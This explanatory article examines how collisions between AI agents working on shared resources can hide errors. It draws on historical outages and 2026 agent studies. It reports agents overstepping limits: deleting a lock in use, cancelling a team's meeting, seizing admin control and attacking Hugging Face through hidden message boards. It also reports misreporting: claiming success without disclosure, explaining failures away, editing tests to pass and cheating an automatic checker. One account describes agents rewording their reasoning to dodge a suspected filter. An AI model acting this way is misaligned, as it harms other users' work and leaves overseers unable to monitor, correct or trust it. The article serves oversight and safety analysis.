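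Honest agents produced a useful signal through reports and warnings rather than collisions. All 84 Claude Opus 5.5 agents that saw an accepted cheat reported the faulty test, which was the source of the problem. When an honest gpt-5.6-luna agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of its teammates cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if it already showed the cheat as accepted. To stop the cheating, an overseer would have had to read such a warning before the automatic check approved the first cheat.

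## How can a collision hide an error?

A collision with another agent's work can make a faulty edit harder to find. The collision may erase the edit, or software and people may respond to the collision in ways that remove the warning. The best-documented cases are an outage at a cloud company in 2025, the North American blackout of 2003 and a series of radiation overdoses in the 1980s. None of them involved language models, unlike an outage at OpenAI in July 2026, but in each, several processes used the same data at the same time, as agents do.

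### An overwrite destroys the evidence

In the connection-limit example, agent A's save could replace a dangerous value from agent B and leave no trace of it. If B meant to write 120 but wrote 1,200, it may still report that it raised the limit by 20. Nobody would then know that B made the mistake, and B may have made it in other files too.

Li and colleagues counted 120 overwritten deliverables among sub-agents. Changes like these can also make the wrong agent look responsible for an error. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the main agent sometimes edited a module that a sub-agent had written. In 7 of the 70 runs in which sub-agents wrote code, it made 12 edits that were each followed by failures in at least five previously passing tests, which the agents couldn't see. In total, 197 tests stopped passing, and 108 never passed again. Someone who tested only the finished program might blame the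 sub-agents for those 108 failures. The other 89 tests passed again at some point, so the finished program may show no sign that they ever failed.

*Fleet Interference*, a personal blog post, describes an overwrite that left behind data that looked valid. The blogger shares a code repository with five AI agents that work around the clock and have made about 50,000 commits. The repository's state files include `agents.json`, which listed 136 agents.

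On March 28, 2026, the author had uncommitted scripts and ran `git pull --rebase` to fetch the agents' latest work. Git set the uncommitted changes aside in a stash, brought in the agents' commits, and then tried to reapply the stash. The agents had changed some of the same state files, so the stash conflicted with their work. Six state files ended up corrupted, and by the time the author noticed, the list in `agents.json` was empty.

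The post calls the corruption silent but also mentions merge conflicts in the state files, so there was some warning. It doesn't explain how the list became empty. When a stash conflicts, git normally leaves both versions in the file with markers between them. Perhaps another program couldn't read the marked-up file, treated the list of agents as empty, and saved it that way. This second overwrite would have destroyed the evidence of the conflict.

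An empty list can be harder to notice than a damaged one, because programs read it without an error. The same author had a worker that found no agents to process and exited normally. Its assignments were in a file that the author had never committed, so the worker's separate worktree didn't contain them. The author now makes crashed workers leave an empty result labeled "fallback", because without the label a crash could look the same as having nothing to do.

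### A retry turns a refused write into a success

When a version check rejects a save, the result depends on which steps the software repeats. In this example, both agents start from version 1, which contains 100, and B has already saved 120 as version 2.

| Step | Software repeats only the save | Software repeats the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| A saves 130, based on version 1 | Refused | Refused |
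| The software prepares another attempt | It looks up the current version number, 2 | It reads the current value, 120 |
| A's second save | 130, labeled as based on version 2 | 150, based on version 2 |
| Outcome | Accepted, and B's increase is lost | Accepted, and both increases survive |

If the check refuses a save and the software then repeats only the save, the update is still lost. The agent may not know about the refusal, because a software library may handle the retry.

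Repeating the calculation is correct, but it can hide a mistake. If B had mistakenly written 1,200, A's second attempt would produce 1,230. Software designed only to complete the save would not check why the limit had jumped from 100 to 1,200, though a person who saw the jump might have asked.

Retries also played a part in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage on October 19 and 20, 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage began with two automated processes that maintained DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. DNS translates the name of a service into the numerical addresses of its machines.

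A program called the Planner regularly drew up a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three programs called Enactors worked independently, so the system could keep running if one failed. Each Enactor took the latest plan and applied it one by one to DynamoDB's endpoints, the names through which customers reach the service. Before starting, it checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied. An Enactor that found another one updating the same endpoint kept retrying until its own update went through.

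The outage happened in five steps:

1. One Enactor ran into unusually long delays and had to retry its update on several endpoints.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every endpoint.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same moment, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
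5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which the endpoint was now using, so the endpoint lost all its addresses.

The collision was the overwrite in step 4. Like agent A, the delayed Enactor relied on information that had changed since it checked. The early sign was the run of delays and retries, which AWS's engineers could have seen if they were monitoring them. AWS calls the delays unusually high but doesn't mention an alarm for them. Counting retries might not have made a good alarm, because Enactors were supposed to retry when they interfered with each other. The time since an Enactor's last check would have been more informative. A fresh check before each write would have been better still, because it could have prevented the old plan from being written.

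The damage was visible at once. From 11:48 PM Pacific time, customers and other AWS services couldn't connect to DynamoDB in the region. By 12:38 AM, engineers had traced the problem to its DNS records, and by 2:25 AM they had restored them. They had to do this by hand because deleting the plan had left the Enactors unable to apply another one. Problems in other services continued until the afternoon.

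### An agent resolves a conflict by dropping one side

When git reports a textual conflict, an agent often has to resolve it. In the earlier timeout example, suppose agent A chose 60 seconds because a supplier's system is slow, and agent B chose 10 because customers are giving up. A third agent, told to finish the merge, keeps 60, deletes the conflict markers and commits the result. The program compiles. If B added a test that expects 10, that test fails, but the agent may change the expected value to 60 so that it passes. The merged code then shows no sign that the agents disagreed about something a person should probably have decided.

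B's commit is still in the repository, but it is easy to miss. If the merged file is identical to A's version, git's default history for that file leaves out B's change. The usual display of the merge commit also leaves out the file, because it shows only files that differ from both branches.

Keeping only one side of a merge conflict isn't necessarily a mistake. Shen (2026) notes in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* that human developers resolve a large share of genuine conflicts that way. In one of the paper's examples, the developer kept one side, while two language models each produced a reasonable combination of both. An overseer who treated every dropped side as an error would therefore get many false alarms.

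Older merge tools are less likely to hide a conflict, because they leave it in place when their rules don't cover it. Shen found that one such tool, KDiff3, left 45 of 49 genuine Java conflicts unresolved. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were instructed to resolve every conflict, left none unresolved. GPT-5.4 matched the developer's solution in 55% of cases and Gemini in 59%. The true success rates are probably higher, because the AI judge that compared the solutions had rejected about a third of the acceptable ones in an earlier test. But 96% of the models' solutions to genuine conflicts passed a check for leftover conflict markers, invalid syntax and duplicate declarations, so many of the wrong ones must have passed too.

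Letting a model leave a conflict unresolved helps only if the model can identify the conflicts it is likely to get wrong. *Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) instructed models to return a conflict unchanged if they were unsure how to resolve it. The table shows the results for four of the models on Java code. The last column, calculated from the others, excludes the conflicts that a model left in place.

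| Model | Left in place | Same code as the developer | Different code | Share of resolutions that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4% | 62.5% | 34.1% | 35% |
| o3 Pro | 10.6% | 54.3% | 35.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.2% | 51.2% | 27.6% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 42.4% | 39.7% | 17.9% | 31% |

Grok 4 left about 12 times as many conflicts unresolved as Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet its resolutions differed from the developers' almost as often. Grok may have been worse at merging and reached similar accuracy only by leaving more conflicts unresolved. Either way, about a third of each model's resolutions differed from the developers', so an overseer couldn't assume that a resolved conflict was an easy one. Some of the differing resolutions may have been as good as the developers', and newer models may do better.

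Schesch and Ernst consider a wrong merge worse for a programmer than an unresolved conflict. If a wrong merge does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, and all different code counts as wrong, then on 100 Java conflicts Gemini would score 62.5 − 2 × 34.1 = −5.7 and Grok would score 39.7 − 2 × 17.9 = 3.9. By that measure, Grok would be more useful, even though it resolved far fewer conflicts correctly. An overseer who wants to hear about disagreements has another reason to prefer Grok.

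### A real fault passes for a timing glitch

*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) defines a flaky test as one that both passes and fails on the same version of the code. A slow network or a busy computer can cause this, so a failure may have nothing to do with the latest change. According to *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026), a common response is to rerun a failed test and accept the result if it passes once.

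A race condition can make a test behave in exactly this way. If it causes a test to fail in a fraction q of runs, and the software allows n attempts, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − qⁿ

If a test gets four attempts and needs to pass only once, a race that makes half of runs fail gets through 94% of the time, and one that makes 90% of runs fail gets through 34% of the time. A bug that makes every run fail never gets through. Rerunning tests therefore works well for ordinary bugs but tends to hide those that depend on timing, which include many collisions.

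*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites data in which developers reran only 3.2% of builds, but about 68% of those had a different outcome when rerun. The developers were usually right that the result was unreliable, but that doesn't mean their code was sound. The work recommends recording every attempt, because software that retries until a test passes will otherwise favor changes that pass by luck.

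Agents that share a folder have an even better excuse for ignoring test failures. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that one agent's edits can make another's tests fail even when the second agent's work isn't at fault. Tests written by agents may also be less reliable than those written by humans. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), software flagged an average of 43.5% of agent-written tests as potentially flaky, compared with 30.1% of human-written ones. The agents' tests more often used random values or read and wrote files.

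Agents already tend to explain failures away. *FeatureArc* (2026) had coding agents add features to a program in stages. In 367 stages, the agent finished while its own tests were still failing, and in 321 of these (87.5%), it described the failure as unrelated to its change or older than it. Hidden tests of the new feature passed in about 166 of the 367 stages (45.2%), so they must have failed in at least 155 of the 321. Some of the agents' explanations could still have been right, because their own tests and the hidden tests may have failed for different reasons. But an overseer shouldn't accept such an explanation without checking it.

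The most serious example of this kind is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electron beams or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known cases in which patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In July 1985, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

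The manufacturer, AECL, couldn't reproduce the problem. It suspected that a switch had briefly failed, improved the switch system, and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner think that a software error probably caused the overdose, because the machine's behavior and the patient's injuries resembled those in a 1987 accident that AECL traced to a race condition. A few months after the Hamilton accident, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed burns from another overdose, but the hospital didn't believe the machine was responsible, partly because of the improvements to the switch system.

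Two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986 revealed a different race condition. One part of the software handled the operator's typing while another set up the beam. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds, and the software missed most changes made during that time. If the operator finished the correction before the magnets were set, the beam kept its X-ray settings while the equipment in front of it moved into position for electrons. An X-ray treatment needs about 100 times as much beam current as an electron treatment, because a filter absorbs much of the beam's energy. The software could therefore produce the stronger beam without the filter.

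After the second accident, the hospital's physicist and the operator practiced until they could type fast enough to reproduce the fault. An AECL engineer tried the next day and couldn't reproduce it until the physicist explained how quickly to type.

The same fault existed in an older machine, the Therac-20, but had injured no one there. The Therac-20 had separate electrical circuits that kept the beam from turning on when its settings were wrong. Ever since a radiation therapy center at the University of Chicago got its Therac-20, fuses and circuit breakers had tripped whenever a new class of students started using it. This could happen three times a week and then not again for months. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and some of those corrections triggered the fault.

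The center's physicist, Frank Borger, found the connection only after hearing about the accidents in Tyler. Leveson and Turner call the fault "just a nuisance" on the Therac-20, because the hardware protected patients. But this protection also gave people less reason to investigate. The hospital's staff could have noticed that the failures followed new classes, but only AECL was well placed to see that they mattered for another machine, and even its quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the two machines shared some software. AECL had built the Therac-25 with fewer hardware protections and relied more on software, so patients were the first to notice the fault, when they felt burning or shocks during treatment. AECL and the hospitals took much longer to establish what had happened.

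### People stop responding to frequent alarms

The Therac-25 gave warnings, but too many. Malfunction messages were common, and most had nothing to do with patient safety. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. When the machine paused, the operator could press the P key to continue, up to five times before the machine required a full reset.

During the first Tyler accident, the screen displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received only 6 of the planned 202 units. The available documentation described the message only as a "dose input 2" error. The operator pressed P, as usual, and the machine turned the beam on again. An operator involved in one of the overdoses later testified to having become insensitive to such malfunctions, and had also learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose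 was virtually impossible.

Suppose a machine pauses 10 times a day on 250 working days a year, and one of those 2,500 pauses involves an overdose. Someone who always presses P will be right 99.96% of the time. Even a careful person can form this habit, because each harmless pause gives them more reason to expect the next one to be harmless, until the dangerous pause looks to them like all the others.

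After the Hamilton accident, Canadian regulators asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions stop the treatment completely. AECL instead reduced how many times an operator could continue after a malfunction, from five to three. After the Tyler accidents, the US Food and Drug Administration insisted that dose malfunctions stop treatment and that the machine give clearer warnings.

People who supervise agents can mute a whole category of alarms with one setting. For example, a team might set its monitoring software to ignore conflicts in lockfiles, because agents regenerate those files constantly and the conflicts are nearly always harmless. If an agent then causes a lockfile conflict by adding a malicious package whose name closely resembles a real one's, the software won't warn anyone.

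### A collision can stop the alarms themselves

On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. One of its causes was a collision inside the control-room software of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. A manager at GE Energy, which made the software, explained in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) that a coding error let two processes write to the same data structure at the same time. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

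The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:20 | Some remote terminals begin to fail, and the system automatically pages the IT staff |
| 14:32 | A neighboring company, AEP, calls about a line that briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy's operator has no alarm for it and dismisses the call |
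| 14:41 | The main server fails, and the frozen alarm program moves to a backup |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | The IT staff finish restarting the main server and believe they have fixed it, but the alarms are still frozen |
| 15:41 | The third line disconnects for good |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the IT staff that the alarms aren't working |
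| About 16:06 | The wider blackout begins |

The IT staff received automatic pages about the failed servers but didn't tell the operators. When they restarted the main server, its diagnostics showed that all the expected programs were running, including the alarm program, which was running but frozen. The staff didn't ask the operators whether alarms were coming in. The operators knew much less about the servers, but they did get phone calls about problems that their screens didn't show, and they trusted the screens instead.

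Much of the information they needed was still available. Apart from the alarms, the system mostly kept collecting accurate data and sending it to other organizations, including AEP. The regional coordinator, MISO, received alarms about FirstEnergy's equipment, but its staff missed them. The collision turned off the alarms for nearly two hours without producing a warning that anyone correctly understood.

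The software fault shows how hard a race condition can be to find, even after a disaster. Engineers needed about eight weeks to identify it and had to add delays to the software to reproduce it. GE Energy said the software had run for more than three million hours without the fault appearing. The fault didn't cause the blackout on its own, and the final report put most of the blame on FirstEnergy, including for its failure to trim trees near its power lines.

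An alarm system can be set up to warn people when it stops working, but FirstEnergy's wasn't. Someone who watches for collisions between agents has the same problem, because a day with no recorded collisions might mean that the agents kept out of each other's way or that the recording program had crashed.

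## What do agents do when they notice each other's changes?

An agent is usually the first to notice when a save fails or a file changes unexpectedly. A person learns of the collision only if the agent mentions it or someone later reads the logs. In experiments from 2026, agents often recognized such conflicts, but they usually acted before mentioning them, and some never mentioned them.

### Do agents report a conflict?

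*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a resource they need is already in use. In each of 268 cases, the agent received a task that required something a program was already using for useful work, such as a file lock, a network port, disk space or a meeting room. The agent had enough access to stop the program but wasn't told whether it was allowed to. The researchers ran 17 models through three coding tools.

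Agents explicitly recognized the conflict in 64.7% of runs. In 68.5% of those runs, or about 44% of all runs, they deliberately interfered with the other task anyway, for instance by stopping it or deleting its files. The agent finished its own task while the other task failed in 44.5% of runs. This rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max.

In one run, an agent encountered git's index lock. Mikhalev's test showed that errors from this lock are one of the few warnings git gives when two writers share a directory. The agent deleted the lock while another process was still using it, then carried on.

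Even when agents told the user about a conflict, they rarely let the user decide what to do. They interfered before the user decided in 65.6% of the runs where they reported the conflict, and stopped and waited in only 19.4%.

The researchers also read the agents' final answers in runs where one agent had deliberately interfered with another, finished its own task and caused the other to fail. In 31.9% of these runs, the agent reported success without mentioning the conflict or its own interference. The test was lenient, since mentioning either one counted as disclosure. In one case, a user asked an agent running Qwen3.8-Max to book a room for eight people. The agent canceled a team's recurring meeting to free the only suitable room, then reported that it had made the booking and sent the invitations. The team would probably notice the missing meeting but would have to work out why it was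 gone.

When Xie and colleagues asked agents to avoid affecting existing tasks, deliberate interference fell by only about 7 percentage points, to 49.9% of runs. The share of takeovers that went unmentioned hardly changed (32.8%, compared with 32.1% without the instruction).

Every case was designed to contain a conflict, and the tools let agents act without anyone's approval, so these rates don't show how often agents do this in ordinary use. A language model judged the agents' behavior, and its judgments seem reliable. The researchers checked 50 about interference and 50 about disclosure, and found one mistake.

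### A turf war in a shared folder

The other task in ClashBench was an ordinary program that couldn't interfere with the agent in return. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, describes a case in which agents interfered with each other. Mythos 5 agents were solving math problems when a setup fault put some of them in the same folder. They shared files, tools and a limit on requests. Many of them shut down the others' processes and tried to protect their own. The card calls this a "multiagent turf war" and reports only one instance.

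Some of the agents thought their processes kept stopping because a safety filter was reacting to certain words in their reasoning, so they decided to use different words. No such filter was involved, but the collision had led them to make their reasoning harder to monitor.

Anthropic discovered the incident through automated monitoring of its internal traffic. The card doesn't mention any agent reporting the problem.

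### Three agents, one backend and three languages

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment inspired by behavior it had seen in real use. It didn't identify the incident, but the turf war described in the June system card fits, and that description appears to be Anthropic's first public account of such behavior.

Each episode used three copies of the same Claude model. Each copy worked on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and could change the software on a fourth, which ran a Python backend (the part of an application that users don't see). Each agent had instructions to rewrite the backend in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and didn't know at first that the others existed. The researchers watched the agents for four hours per episode and ran 120 episodes per model.

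All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. Suppose the Rust agent installs its version and later finds a TypeScript version running in its place. It can see that someone has undone its work, but not that the other agent was also following a user's instructions. If the Rust agent then stops the TypeScript program to protect its own, the TypeScript agent has good reason to think it is under attack. Khatua and colleagues found that such wrong expectations were common among earlier models, even when the agents could talk to each other.

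The agents sabotaged each other's work more and more aggressively, and some disguised their programs. One agent running Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same series as Mythos 5, considered taking away the others' access. It recognized that this might harm "real colleagues" but worried that an endless series of replacements would make the server unusable.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. The last column of the table shows what someone watching only the server would expect to see afterward.

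| Outcome | How the episode ended | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent took away the others' access | One version keeps running |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue | One version keeps running |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a resolution | The versions stop replacing each other |
| Not settled | The agents never resolved the conflict | The versions keep replacing each other |

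Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120). Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

Some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 ended in a truce after one agent had locked out the others and then restored their access. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can be quicker to use force. Each agent faced only copies of itself, which tend to act alike, so a model that usually agrees to a truce might do worse against one that doesn't.

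### How a truce can hide the disagreement

In many of the truces, the agents realized that they had been given conflicting instructions and were not enemies. They apologized in text files or commit messages, removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict, and asked a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly." A person would learn more from such an explanation than from a failed merge, because the agents had worked out that their users wanted incompatible things.

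In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter themselves with a performance contest between their languages. In one, the Rust agent proposed the contest partly because it expected to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favor Rust, and reminded itself not to be too obvious about it. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed control of the code to the Rust agent, and abandoned their users' instructions.

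Only one language could win, so at least two users were going to be disappointed. Performance is also a sensible criterion for choosing a language. But the user who wanted Go might have had a different reason, such as a team that knew no Rust, and the contest couldn't account for that.

Both kinds of ending count as truces, and Anthropic doesn't report how many there were of each. The 98% measures only how often Mythos 5 agents stopped fighting, so we can't use it to work out how often a person would have learned what the fight was about.

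If an overseer counts how often one version of the backend replaces another, the count is high during the fight and drops to zero after the truce, whether a person or the agents chose the language. If the agents chose, the three users' instructions still contradict each other, and the user who wanted Go may set off the same conflict by starting a new session the next day. Until then, that user will learn that the backend isn't in Go only by looking at it or if the agent admits that it didn't follow instructions.

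The collision count also drops to zero when one agent forces its changes through or passively lets the other's stand. Only unresolved conflicts keep producing a signal, and these came mainly from the older models. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each left dozens of episodes unresolved after four hours, while most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two. An overseer therefore has less time to notice a conflict when the agents are better at ending it.

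### Reports that nobody reads

An agent's request for a human helps only if someone is paying attention. *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, describes 100 agents that tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents shared a library of results and could message each other. One found it could fool the automatic checker by turning a conjecture into a trivial statement. Other agents saw the fake proofs in the library and copied the trick until there were no open problems left.

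The cheating was also a collision, because the fake proofs closed problems that honest agents were still working on. Some of the honest agents noticed, warned the others, proposed repairs to the checker, and filed complaints through a channel that was supposed to reach the organizers. According to tbreak, a technology news site, one agent reproduced the flaw, refused to use it, and quit. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that nobody monitored the complaints during the run, and the researchers read them only afterward.

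Another 62 agents never learned about the trick. When they finished thinking, they found no problems left to work on. Some kept checking for new ones, while others left because they assumed the run was complete. An overseer who looked only at the list of open problems might have made the same mistake.

Agents don't always complain, either. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a group of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. As of August 2026, there was no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group. Anderson suggests that agents were unlikely to find the group's hidden message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so perhaps few honest agents saw it.

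An agent that has noticed a problem may also fail to convince the others. In another experiment, Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, but each agent also had facts that the others lacked, and together these favored the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, even though a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A group may similarly ignore a collision that only one of its agents has seen.

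### Does it help to know what the other agent is doing?

The agents in the migration experiment fought partly because they didn't know each other's instructions. Mediratta and colleagues tried several ways of giving agents more information. In the runs described here, pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents were given requests that seemed to require incompatible changes to the same code, although a careful programmer could satisfy both. Pairs working in parallel succeeded 26% of the time when each agent was told that the other existed, compared with 16% when they weren't told, a difference that could be due to chance.

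In other runs, the agents took turns, and some could see a history of the earlier agent's edits. Across all the researchers' tasks, seeing this history raised the share of handoffs in which an agent overwrote its predecessor's work from 15% to 30%. Judging from the logs, agents appear to have compared the earlier edits with their own request, and often judged them to be failed attempts at it and replaced them. Agents without the history sometimes treated the same code as an existing part of the program and built on it.

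Overwriting seems to have done damage. The finished program met the first agent's request in 37% of the runs with an overwrite, compared with 73% of the others. This is a reason to be careful about showing agents the edit history, but the history is still worth keeping because it helps people investigate collisions.

Messages also helped less than one might expect. Agents usually wrote about the right piece of code and often agreed on a plan, but they left about a third of the messages they received unread, and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. A warning about a conflicting change often reached an agent after it had started work.

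The agents did much better when each could see the other's full request and both were told to solve the two problems together. In 85% of these conversations, they decided who would be responsible for the disputed code. Conflicts fell from 67% of runs to 18%, and the agents satisfied both requests in 56% of runs, compared with 20–22% when they could only exchange messages through a shared file.

In 15% of the conversations, one agent withdrew and the other did all the work. This resembles the end of the programming-language contest, except that the remaining agent was trying to satisfy both users. Agents can reasonably settle a collision themselves if their instructions are compatible, but a person should decide if they aren't. An agent that knows only its own instructions can't tell whether they are compatible with the other agent's.

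### Why collisions might become rarer

In those runs, fewer conflicts went along with better results, but Anthropic's game-building experiment shows that this isn't always true. The agents could discuss their work on a shared forum, and the researchers tried groups of 10 to 80 agents and three kinds of prompt. One told the agents to form teams, another suggested which teams to form, and the third put one agent in charge as CEO. The choice of prompt made little difference.

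In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and agents running Opus 4.6 opened 980. They closed few of them, partly because of conflicts, and the share they merged fell steeply as the groups grew.

Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files, while those running Sonnet 5 shared files and still merged most of their work. Anthropic could distinguish the two because it also measured how much code the agents shared. For example, if an agent wrote 80 of the 100 lines in a file, its code sharing for that file is 20%.

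A drop in conflicts can therefore mean that agents are working separately or that they have become better at working together. Measuring code sharing as well would help an overseer tell which. Agents that work together well may fix each other's errors, but they may also resolve disagreements that a person would have wanted to know about.

Neither explanation means that the work is sounder, because a merged pull request shows only that the code was added. Even the Sonnet 5 agents, which combined sharing and merging best, built bad games.

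Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 edits a month, of which 50 are faulty and 200 run into conflicts. The company switches to a newer model, and conflicts fall to 20. This drop doesn't show whether faulty edits fell to 10, stayed at 50 or rose to 100. To find out, the company would have to check a sample of the edits that merged without a conflict.

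## What did an outage caused by agents reveal at OpenAI in 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A week earlier, agents had overloaded a server inside OpenAI until it stopped working. Investigators found that agents had taken control of the server, but didn't realize how closely the agents were working together. OpenAI restarted its tests two days later.

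The agents were supposed to work separately, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). But they could all install software from the same package repository, Artifactory, and many of them used the same login. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the repository asking others to upload it. Other agents began leaving notes too, and the repository became an improvised message board.

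OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline on August 26. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked from OpenAI's records, and their scope did not include OpenAI's handling of the incident. They covered mainly July 7 to 13, so we mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the earlier warnings.

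### The warnings

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handle the outage don't know about the board |
| June 27 | A security tool detects a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones answer | Responders trace it to agents using the message board; on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
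| July 4 | Heavy agent activity makes the repository unavailable | A monitoring alert on July 5 starts an investigation |
| July 5 | Responders find an unauthorized account and other signs of administrator-level control | OpenAI takes the repository offline, cancels the agents' logins and builds a replacement |
| July 7 | Tests of the agents' hacking skills resume | |
| July 8 | Agents are leaving each other messages again | OpenAI's timeline shows no alert |
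| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flags unusual activity involving access to the repository | OpenAI begins stopping the tests five and a half hours later, and connects them to the attack the next day |

OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue on June 27. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software, so the staff may have expected some suspicious network activity.

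A collision that causes an outage is harder to dismiss than an ordinary alarm, because it stops other people's work and someone has to restore the service. But an outage also directs attention to the service, and in this case the responders repaired the server without finding out why so many agents had been misusing it.

### How useful was the outage as a signal?

The outage was a collision only in a broad sense. The agents' combined activity blocked all of them from using the repository, but no two edits contradicted each other. Unlike contradictory edits, which show what agents disagree about, the overloaded server showed only that their total activity was too high.

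The alarm was correct, since agents had gained administrator-level control on June 26. But one correct alarm isn't enough to estimate how often such alarms are correct, and OpenAI doesn't say how often the repository had failed for ordinary reasons. Thousands of agents installing software at once might also overload it. The responders found the intrusion because they looked for unusual activity while restoring the service. If they had only restarted the server or added capacity, they might have missed it.

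Outages were an insensitive signal of misbehavior, since the agents misbehaved for weeks without causing one. They first reached the internet through the repository on May 26, and OpenAI's timeline shows no outage until July 4. It shows none after the rebuild either, although the agents used the new message board heavily. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. The agents split many of the files into pieces, which brought the number of separate entries to more than a million. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which an overseer waiting for another outage would have missed entirely.

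The outage also came late. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, almost nine days after the agents gained administrator-level control and 54 days after the first note. But this was still more than five days before the agents first got secret data out of Hugging Face's systems, early enough for OpenAI to have prevented the attack. OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitoring. Such a monitor could still be more useful than the outage, even with less notice, because it could show what the agents were trying to do.

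The outage did not show which agents were responsible. With a shared login, the repository's access records would not have been enough to tell them apart. On July 5, responders found an unauthorized account and changed settings, which showed that someone had taken control but not that many agents were helping each other.

The agents' notes would have been more informative. In the first one, an agent asked for a missing file, which suggested that it had a task it couldn't complete. OpenAI later found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the July message board. Someone who compared the notes with the test results could have seen that agents were cheating mostly on tasks that might be impossible. OpenAI could then have removed those tasks or given the agents an acceptable way to give up.

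OpenAI removed the shared login, blocked the route that had given agents administrator-level control, and reported the flaw to the repository's developer. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, the company believed it had fixed the problem. These repairs were sensible for a break-in, but the agents still had tasks they couldn't solve and a server they could all write to.

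By 17:00 UTC on July 8, some agents had found a new way to leave messages and used it to create a board. About six hours later, another agent that didn't know about this board started a second one, which most agents would go on to use. Since agents had created two boards independently on the same day, deleting one was unlikely to stop them for long.

OpenAI later acknowledged a similar problem with its view of the whole incident. According to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

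### Did OpenAI clear the message board without detecting it?

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, says OpenAI cleared the original message board "without detecting it". The article, published the same day as OpenAI's technical report, draws on a talk OpenAI researchers gave at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. After that talk, a commentator could reasonably think the outage had been the first sign of trouble. For example, thezvi wrote in *What Happened* that OpenAI "finally noticed" when the agents crashed the server.

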